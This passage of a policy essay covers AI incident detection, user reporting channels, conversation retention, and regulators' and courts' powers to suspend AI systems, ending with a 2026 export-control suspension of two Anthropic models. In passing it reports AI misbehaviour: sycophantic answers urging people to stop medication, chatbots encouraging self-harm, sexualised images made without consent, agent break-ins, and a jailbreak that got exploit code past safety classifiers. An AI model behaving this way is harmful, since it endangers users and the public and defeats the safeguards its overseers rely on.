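*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) seems to offer much stronger evidence that operators miss failures. It examines 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, selected from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Operators detected only 24 of these through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456.

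Mumtaz and colleagues then used software to search the reports for signs that operators had done what various rules require. For the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU AI Act, they classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the others. Nearly all the incidents happened before that duty applied to anyone, so "compliant" can only mean that the report contains some sign of monitoring.

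The comparison is close to circular. Mumtaz and colleagues used keywords and the way the incident came to light to decide whether an operator had been monitoring its system. An incident detected by the operator's monitoring was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring. They report a statistically significant difference, but a significance test cannot correct for the circularity. The result does not show that operators who monitor their systems behave better in other ways.

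Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the figure of 24 in 480, which is that a company has little reason to publicise a fault it finds and fixes privately. Suppose companies detect 900 of 1,000 faults themselves and fix 890 of them privately. The other ten become public, as do the 100 that outsiders find. A database would then contain 110 incidents, only 9% of them detected internally, even though the companies had found 90% of the faults.

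Mumtaz and colleagues probably lowered the figure further by screening out cases of malicious misuse, scams and impersonation, which are among the harms that classifiers and abuse teams look for. So the study is good evidence that outsiders find many faults operators have missed or kept quiet about, but it cannot show what share of all faults operators detect.

### Buttons, bounties and databases

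Operators miss some problems, so they need reports from outside, and each way of collecting reports favours some kinds of problem over others. Social media favours problems that are easy to show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of absurd flattery, including answers that encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking posts, whereas a fault that affects a small group may never attract attention.

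The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are easier to use, but people press them for many reasons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that OpenAI had used these ratings in training and later named them as one cause of the flattery. People tend to approve of answers that please them, so training on their ratings contributed to a fault that the ratings could have helped OpenAI detect.

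Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI and found that eight offered users no way to give feedback on the AI. Many of the others used a slightly altered version of a general form for bugs or customer satisfaction, and some had no category for harm, bias or offensive content. They also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. When asked to imagine a serious problem, some users skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for a "report" option or customer support. The test was small and involved only one company's customers, but operators could easily add a clearly labelled option for reporting harm next to those buttons.

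Asking users why an output was harmful, and to whom, also helps. In *WeAudit* (2025), a study of how users can check generative AI for harm, people who build AI products found these explanations useful. Dozens of the reports were still hard to interpret.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws. It attracts people with technical skill, and companies mostly pay for flaws that security teams already know how to handle. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Among policies that addressed each problem, 90% accepted reports about techniques for copying a model, but only 45% accepted reports about harmful output, 27% about jailbreaks and 17% about invented facts. Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with these policies concerned harmful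 content. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot invents criminal convictions may therefore find that the company has a reporting form but doesn't accept reports about that problem.

Third-party flaw disclosure covers more, since researchers report any serious flaw, including bias, whether or not there is a reward. According to Dai and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors maps the existing methods and the law and sets out a sample procedure for reports. Piao and colleagues describe calls for standard forms, legal protection for researchers, and a relay that passes reports of flaws to other companies in the supply chain. In the hospital example, a relay could have warned the sepsis company about the faulty transcripts. The main bias in this reporting is toward systems that researchers can reach, such as public chatbots, which anyone can test. Few outsiders can test a city's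 rent-subsidy software.

Incident databases collect cases from many companies, mostly from news stories, so they over-represent events that journalists find interesting. They rarely record how much people use each system. If a database lists 12 incidents for a chatbot with 500 million users and 3 for one with 5 million, the second chatbot has 25 times as many incidents per user. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from such databases for this reason, and want operators to publish figures such as hours of use or the number of actions their agents take.

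Dai and colleagues propose a channel that would combine many people's reports about one AI system. The organisation running the channel would decide in advance what pattern in the reports should trigger action. They base the idea on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which looks for problems that occur more often than usual after a particular vaccine. In a hospital, doctors' reports might together show that an AI note-taker makes mistakes when patients have to take a medicine on a schedule, a pattern no single doctor would notice.

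People who never use the system could report too, including applicants refused by a bank's software. This channel would suit the cleaner best. But Dai and colleagues knew of no public version in mainstream use for AI, and it would still depend on people suspecting software was involved.

### Who may read the conversations

An engineer usually has to see the conversation to find the cause of a bad answer. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protected users, but they also kept engineers from examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Pressing thumbs-down can therefore alert the company to a problem and make the conversation easier for engineers to examine.

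The company must also have kept the conversation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* mentions that Anthropic requires customer data for one of its models, Fable 5, to be kept for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks. The statement adds that this creates real difficulties with customers. A hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that nobody else will store their information.

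Keeping conversations for thirty days is probably enough for many attacks, which a company wants to stop within hours, but far too short for harms that take longer to appear. If someone follows a chatbot's advice about a medicine and learns three months later that it damaged their liver, the company will have deleted the conversation. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers of high-risk systems would cover that case, but in Tumbler Ridge eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Keeping everything for years would help with such cases. It would also mean storing millions of people's medical, legal and sexual secrets, almost all irrelevant to any incident, where a thief or a government might obtain them.

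Companies can reduce the risk by removing names or replacing them with codes, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from such data. A conversation about a rare disease in a small town may identify the patient even without a name. Publishing only totals or broad groups, as Clio does, protects people better, but an engineer cannot reproduce a fault from a group label, nor can a harmed person use one to prove what a chatbot told them.

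A sensible compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The model version, the server, the time and any classifier alarms reveal fairly little about a user, so a company could keep them for years. These records might have exposed Anthropic's misdirected requests without anyone reading a conversation. The company could delete the text of conversations much sooner, except those that a classifier has flagged or someone has complained about. It would keep those until the case closed and record the name of every employee who opened them.

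Some harms still go unnoticed until the text is gone. Chatbot users can partly protect themselves by saving important conversations, but the cleaner cannot, because the city and its supplier hold the only record of how the system calculated her income.

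## What powers can courts and regulators use to stop or change a system?

The EU AI Act's powers over high-risk systems do not apply in full until December 2027, and most countries have no comparable law. Authorities that have stopped or changed AI systems have therefore mostly used older laws on privacy, consumer protection, online content and public purchasing. An authority can act only on the kind of wrong its law covers. For example, a privacy regulator that thinks a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice must still find a privacy breach before it can act.

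### Privacy orders in Italy

The GDPR covers nearly every chatbot, because users type in details about themselves and the training text mentions real people. Article 58 lets a data protection authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The authority can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It must identify a breach of the GDPR, but it does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

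Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power on 30 March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT the next day. The order followed a bug on 20 March that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training models on it, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people.

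In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- explain to users and non-users how it used their data for training;
- justify that use by people's consent or by a "legitimate interest" that it had weighed against their rights, instead of by its contract with users;
- let anyone object to the use of their data, and have false information about them corrected or deleted;
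- ask users their age, and introduce a stronger age check by the end of September;
- run a public information campaign.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. OpenAI said that it could not yet correct individual facts in the model's answers, so it offered deletion instead. The teacher whom a chatbot falsely described as a thief could have requested deletion without an account. But OpenAI mostly changed its notices, forms and sign-in page, and someone who asked ChatGPT about a medicine was probably no safer in May than in March. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

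The Garante had already used the same power against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, because the app had no age check and could harm children and emotionally fragile adults. It suspended the order that June, subject to conditions. When it fined Luka €5 million in 2025, it found that the new age check was still inadequate. A regulator that lets a service resume because its developer has promised fixes needs to test those fixes afterwards. In this case, nearly two years passed between Replika's return and the fine.

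The order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was the fastest. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the companies behind it what data they collected and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered a block on 30 January. OpenAI had obeyed a similar order because it wanted European customers, but an authority can do little to make a company with no staff or assets in Europe comply.

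A company can challenge such an order in court, and in Italy it has 30 days to do so, or 60 if it is based abroad. A large company may also be able to avoid a sudden national order by opening a European office, because the authority in that office's country then takes the lead. OpenAI had no such office in March 2023, but its Irish company now provides ChatGPT in Europe. If the Garante acted alone to block ChatGPT today, it would generally have to show an urgent need, and its order could last no more than three months.

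For the cleaner, this route is better than a complaint under the AI Act. A data protection authority must tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing. It can order the city to correct the false figure of €1,500, but it cannot make the city pay the subsidy.

### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Only the FTC can enforce this law, so a harmed person can complain to the agency but cannot sue under it.

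Most FTC cases end in a settlement, which becomes a binding order that usually lasts 20 years. If a company refuses to settle, the FTC can take the case to its own administrative judge, and the company can appeal the final decision to a federal court. The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something.

A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. The company also had to delete the face data it had collected without consent and the photos of users who had closed their accounts. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on facial recognition by default for most users after telling them it would ask first, and had kept users' photos after they closed their accounts.

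WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that WW had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. A company that has to delete only the data can keep the model, which is usually the valuable part. Requiring the company to destroy the model too removes that reward. Whether a company can remove certain data from a model without destroying the whole model remains a separate technical question.

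This remedy depends on how the company got its data. It would not work against the rent-subsidy software, because the developer could have trained it on lawfully obtained bank records and still averaged wages over the wrong period.

In 2023, an FTC order banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The order also required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had developed from them. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted the order.

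The rest of the order imposes duties like those described in earlier sections, on a smaller scale. If Rite Aid uses an automated biometric system again, it must test the system's accuracy, tell customers about it, answer complaints in writing, and stop using the system if the company cannot control the risks. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid switched the system off, and it included no payment to the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

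It is unclear whether the FTC would still order a company to delete a model. The law has not changed, but the best-known deletion orders date from 2019 to 2024. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The FTC is probably most likely to keep ordering deletion in cases about children's data, which it has continued to bring.

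### The blocks on Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Branch writes in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that Grok produced sexualised images of women and children on a large scale without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

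Both governments used laws on online content. Indonesia requires online services not to contain or help spread prohibited material, and its communications ministry can block those that fail to comply. Malaysia bans obscene and indecent content, and its communications regulator can have internet providers block a service. The regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and it found their answers inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report bad images. OECD's *Malaysia Temporarily Bans Grok AI After Harmful Content Incident* mentions 17 complaints, which is very few for a national ban. The regulator did not need many to establish the fault because anyone could see the images on X.

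Just before the blocks, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying customers. Some days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. After X sent the ministry a list of its new measures, Indonesia restored access on 1 February but warned that it would block Grok again if the problem came back.

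The blocks may have hastened these changes, but California, the European Union and Britain were investigating at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much two medium-sized markets contributed. Even after the changes, people in independent tests cited by Branch could still get sexualised images, particularly from Grok's own website and app. A government that restores access should therefore test every version of the product, including those that caused less scandal.

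People can also get around a national block with software that makes them appear to be in another country. xAI could have disabled image editing alone, but internet providers usually cannot, so everyone else loses the whole chatbot, including its help with homework.

### State lawsuits against chatbot companies

American states can sue companies under state consumer-protection laws, which resemble the one the FTC enforces. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, decides whether to sue. States can also claim that a company has created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something everyone is entitled to, such as public safety.

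A trial can take years, but a state can ask for a temporary injunction in the meantime. It generally has to show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause harm money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts sometimes relax the harm requirement when the legislature has authorised the state to seek injunctions. The company can normally appeal at once.

**Florida** sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, as Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, notes. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that the state accuses the company of negligence, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, failing to warn the public and creating a public nuisance. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction. News reports often described this as a request to block ChatGPT, but adults could go on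 using the current version. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida wants the court to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop OpenAI from collecting data about children under 13 without parental consent;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- make ChatGPT less human, for example by restricting its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations.

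Florida's proposed ban on development would last until a third party approved the safeguards, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI’s ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026). As evidence, Florida cites the Hugging Face break-in, other attacks by OpenAI's agents, and an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. However, Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

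Florida argues that OpenAI has already agreed with it. The company had paused training on its most capable models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the United Nations for regulation a few days before. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote. OpenAI replied that it wants policies for the whole industry. A company can consistently want rules for everyone and oppose an order that binds only itself, since its competitors could continue.

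The parties spent most of the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. By July it was before a federal judge, and Florida was trying to get it back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The judge returned it in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That appears to be the latest significant ruling. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the injunction or on whether the allegations are true.

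Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Suits of this kind usually ask for injunctions and financial penalties. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints, but filed separately in eight state courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

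Some of the evidence may be out of date. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the incidents may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would not excuse past harm, but an injunction governs future conduct, so the states need to show that the current product is still dangerous. They may be able to, because in October Common Sense Media, which reviews products for children, tested the new version and called it an "unacceptable risk". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the group found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional.

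Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit from Texas. With California's suit in November, at least 11 states were suing the company. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California wants penalties, an injunction and abatement (an order to remove the danger). In the complaint, the Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered formal demands for evidence with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, the suit may be worth bringing just to get the records, because a judge can order a company to hand them over.

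Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state makes five claims and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. The state alleges that the company marketed its chatbots as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that some chatbots posed as therapists and doctors.

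In October the state released previously secret parts of its complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a chatbot that allegedly told a user worried about their weight to starve for a week or two. In March 2025 another user emailed the company's help centre to report an abusive chatbot. The circumstances are unclear, and the complaint does not give the users' ages. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

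On 12 October, the company filed for bankruptcy. The filing stops most private lawsuits, but a state can usually still enforce its laws and seek an injunction. Collecting a penalty is much harder, because the state has to join the other creditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation report that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million. Penalties for 10,000 wilful violations, at $2,000 each, would equal that amount.

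The bankruptcy also shows that a voluntary correction may not survive a sale. Character.AI had stopped minors from having open-ended chats, but a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse this, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). At that stage, the states only reserved their right to object, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By November, attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. were opposing the sale of users' data, including children's private conversations, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. If a court had already ordered the limits on minors, the states would have had a much stronger claim that a buyer must keep them.

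### Suspension by a public purchaser

A government that buys an AI system can also stop using it. It does not have to prove that the provider broke the law, and it can act the same day if its contract allows. The city did this when it stopped automatic refusals.

Branch, of the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that US federal agencies had a duty to suspend their use of Grok. Under federal policy, agencies must assess an AI system before using it, keep checking it, and stop using it if new evidence reveals risks they cannot adequately reduce. More than 30 organisations had warned the White House about Grok months before the scandal over images in which it undressed people. xAI's safeguards then proved incomplete, and the company had published no safety testing that outsiders could verify. Yet agencies were still using Grok, and the Defense Department was planning to bring it into its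 networks. Branch describes a suspension as routine risk management that does not presume wrongdoing by xAI.

The argument that agencies may suspend Grok is more convincing than the argument that they must. The main federal policy, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to stop a "high-impact" use that does not meet its minimum safeguards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that uses Grok to summarise reports could reasonably say that its use is not high-impact. The memo also allows waivers, and its exclusion of national security systems probably covers much of what the Defense Department wants to do. An outsider who thinks an agency has broken the policy will find it hard to sue, because the memo creates no enforceable rights.

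Branch rejects the objection that it is unfair to single out Grok because every chatbot has flaws. He is right that flaws elsewhere do not excuse Grok's, but his test is whether users can induce a model to produce such images, and determined users can get past the safeguards of most models. A better test would compare how easily this happens and how quickly the company fixes it. An agency could also switch off only image generation, which would deal with the images but not with Branch's wider doubts about xAI's safety testing.

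A purchaser's decision protects only the people that purchaser serves. If one city stops using the rent software, another city can keep using it to refuse people who are paid weekly.

### The powers compared

| Power | Legal test | Who can start it | Speed | What it can order | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law | A breach of the GDPR | A data protection authority, with or without a complaint | Days for an urgent order; years for a fine | Limits or a ban on using data, corrections, deletion, fines | Appeal to a national court |
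| US federal consumer law | Deception, or substantial injury that people cannot avoid and benefits do not outweigh | The FTC | Usually years | Deletion of data and models, bans on a use, testing and complaint duties | Refuse to settle, then appeal |
| Content and communications law | Content that national law prohibits | A communications ministry or regulator | Days | A national block | Ask a national court to review the block |
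| State lawsuits | Deceptive or unfair conduct, negligence or public nuisance | A state attorney general | Months or years; faster if a judge grants a temporary injunction | Changes to the product or its marketing, penalties, removal of a danger | Defend the case, or appeal an injunction |
| Public purchasing | Unacceptable risk, or whatever the contract allows | The agency that bought the system | The same day | An end to that agency's own use | Claim payment under the contract |

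### Delay, poor fit and limits on speech

The FTC and the state lawsuits so far have been too slow for software, as critics say, but the Garante acted against DeepSeek in two days, and the blocks on Grok were also fast. The fast authorities can issue an order themselves and defend it in court afterwards, whereas Florida has to persuade a judge first. If a block is mistaken, users therefore lose access to the system before any judge has reviewed the order. A reasonable compromise is to let a regulator act alone for a few weeks and then require it to justify an extension, much as the GDPR does for urgent orders.

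Critics also object that lawmakers wrote these laws for other purposes. Privacy law led OpenAI to rewrite its notices but not to improve its medical advice, and the FTC can order a harmless model deleted because of where its data came from. States may also win conflicting orders, so that ChatGPT could say "I" in Texas but not in Florida. However, a specialised law can fail to cover events its drafters did not foresee, as SB 53 apparently failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. General laws, such as those on public nuisance, are therefore a useful fallback even where AI-specific rules exist.

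Conflicting orders are also less likely than they seem, because large cases often end in a joint settlement. AsiaOne reports that Meta settled claims by nearly every state in August 2026 for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI could well make a similar deal. That would be quicker than a dozen trials, but it would leave the public without a court's finding on what happened.

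The strongest objection to broad orders is that they would also block lawful use. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. Common Sense Media questions whether the company knows which of its users are teenagers, but a complete ban on minors would certainly prevent a lot of harmless use for homework. A ban on new models would go further, because a county court in Florida would be deciding what people in other states and countries could use.

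In the United States, companies can also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what their chatbots write. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is disputing this defence in federal court. In 2025, at an early stage of a separate case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court decided the question.

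The defence is weaker against some of Florida's requests than others. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a court could stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT safe if the state proves the claim is false. A rule against ChatGPT using the first person would control the wording of billions of lawful answers, and a judge would want good evidence that the wording itself causes harm. Florida would probably have a better chance with an order limited to the conversations it says are dangerous, such as those in which a teenager talks about suicide.

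## How much evidence should a suspension require?

Whether an authority should be able to suspend an AI system first and defend the order later depends on how sure it should be before cutting off the system's users. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable models offline because of what somebody might do with them, although nobody had shown that either model had caused harm.

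### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general release with safety classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. In principle, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could give anyone the abilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

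Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* notes that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon took the findings to the government on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

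Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence under US export-control law before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied the order "until further notice". The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it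 switched off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

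By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, to notify it of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint testing. Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" (quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*).

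Lutnick does not seem to have published the test that Anthropic had to pass. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarises a WIRED report that officials wanted Fable 5 kept offline until Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its safeguards. If the report is right, officials accepted much less, because the new classifier targets one technique.

### What each side knew

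The government's reasons are known mostly from officials' remarks. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". One official told Axios that they had left competitors' models alone because those models were less capable than Mythos.

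Anthropic replied that the finding was trivial. It says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It also says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considers both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for all of these claims.

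The best outside assessment is by Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that the researchers had obtained ordinary help defending software and that the order was misguided. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities.

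However, Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the independent case depends largely on one reader, whom Anthropic chose. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies, wrote in *Thought for the week* that outsiders could not know for certain how severe the problem was.

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about Amazon's report. If Anthropic's retests were wrong, Amazon could easily show it, since it has the report and could run the same models. But the government may have had other evidence. WIRED also reported that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of Fable 5's safeguards. This would be much more worrying if disabling them exposed abilities that no other model has.

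In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That answer is awkward for the government because the Financial Times had reported that agencies in the same department tested and approved Fable 5 in the days before its launch. If CAISI discovered something serious between the Tuesday and the Friday, the public has not seen it.

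### Acting early or waiting for proof

Some harm is irreversible. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's network, switching off the model afterwards will not recover the stolen records or restore the cancelled operations. An authority that waits for proof of harm can act only after such an attack, but it can lift a mistaken suspension at any time.

But if any jailbreak were enough to justify a suspension, hardly any model could stay in use. Anthropic argued on the day of the order that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but Toner also considers it widely accepted that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks.

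A threshold that every model meets also leaves officials free to choose which company to punish. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right. The administration said the order had nothing to do with that dispute, but nobody could check this because it had published no standard.

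An authority also cannot fully undo a mistaken suspension. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 help people find and repair flaws in software, and if a suspension keeps a defender from repairing a flaw in June, an attacker may use it to get in during July. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders opposed the order, and a fear that developers will remove useful abilities from future models to avoid the same treatment. Legion, a legal-technology company, claimed that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*.

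The danger of irreversible harm is a good reason to act before there is proof, but a suspension still requires evidence that keeping that particular model online makes serious harm more likely.

### A worked example

In an invented example, somebody reports a fault in a system, and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault is real. If it is, it will do the public 100 units of harm a day. Suspending the whole system would do its users 5 units of harm a day. A partial restriction, such as blocking one kind of request, would prevent 80% of the harm to the public and do users only 1 unit of harm a day.

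If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is 10% of 100, or 10 a day. Full suspension costs 5. The partial restriction leaves a fifth of the expected harm, which is 2, and adds its own cost of 1, for a total of 3. The second column repeats the calculation for a fault that has only a 2% chance of being real.

| Expected cost per day | 10% chance that the fault is real | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
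| Keep the system running | 10 | 2 |
| Suspend it fully | 5 | 5 |
| Restrict it partly | 3 | 1.4 |

At a 2% chance of a real fault, full suspension is the worst choice and partial restriction is the best. With these costs, partial restriction is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 1.25%, while full suspension becomes the best option only above 20%. An operator that can restrict a system narrowly can therefore act on a fairly weak report, but one that can only switch it off needs a much stronger one.

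The example assumes that suspension prevents all the harm. Suppose instead that attackers could do nine-tenths of the damage with other companies' models. Suspending this one would then mean a loss of 5 a day plus 9 in remaining expected harm. That total of 14 is worse than the 10 expected from doing nothing, which is why it matters so much whether Anthropic's retests are right.

The sum leaves out several other things. Nobody measured the 10%, and an anxious official and a company about to lose revenue would choose very different figures. The users who lose the service are often not the people the fault would hurt. An average also treats a small daily loss like a tiny chance of a disaster, although a government may reasonably accept a larger average loss to avoid the disaster. And the sum covers only one day, when the operator knows least, though a few days of testing may confirm the fault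 or rule it out.

### A fair procedure for emergencies

Both sides of the Fable 5 dispute accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should have the power to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. But he asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

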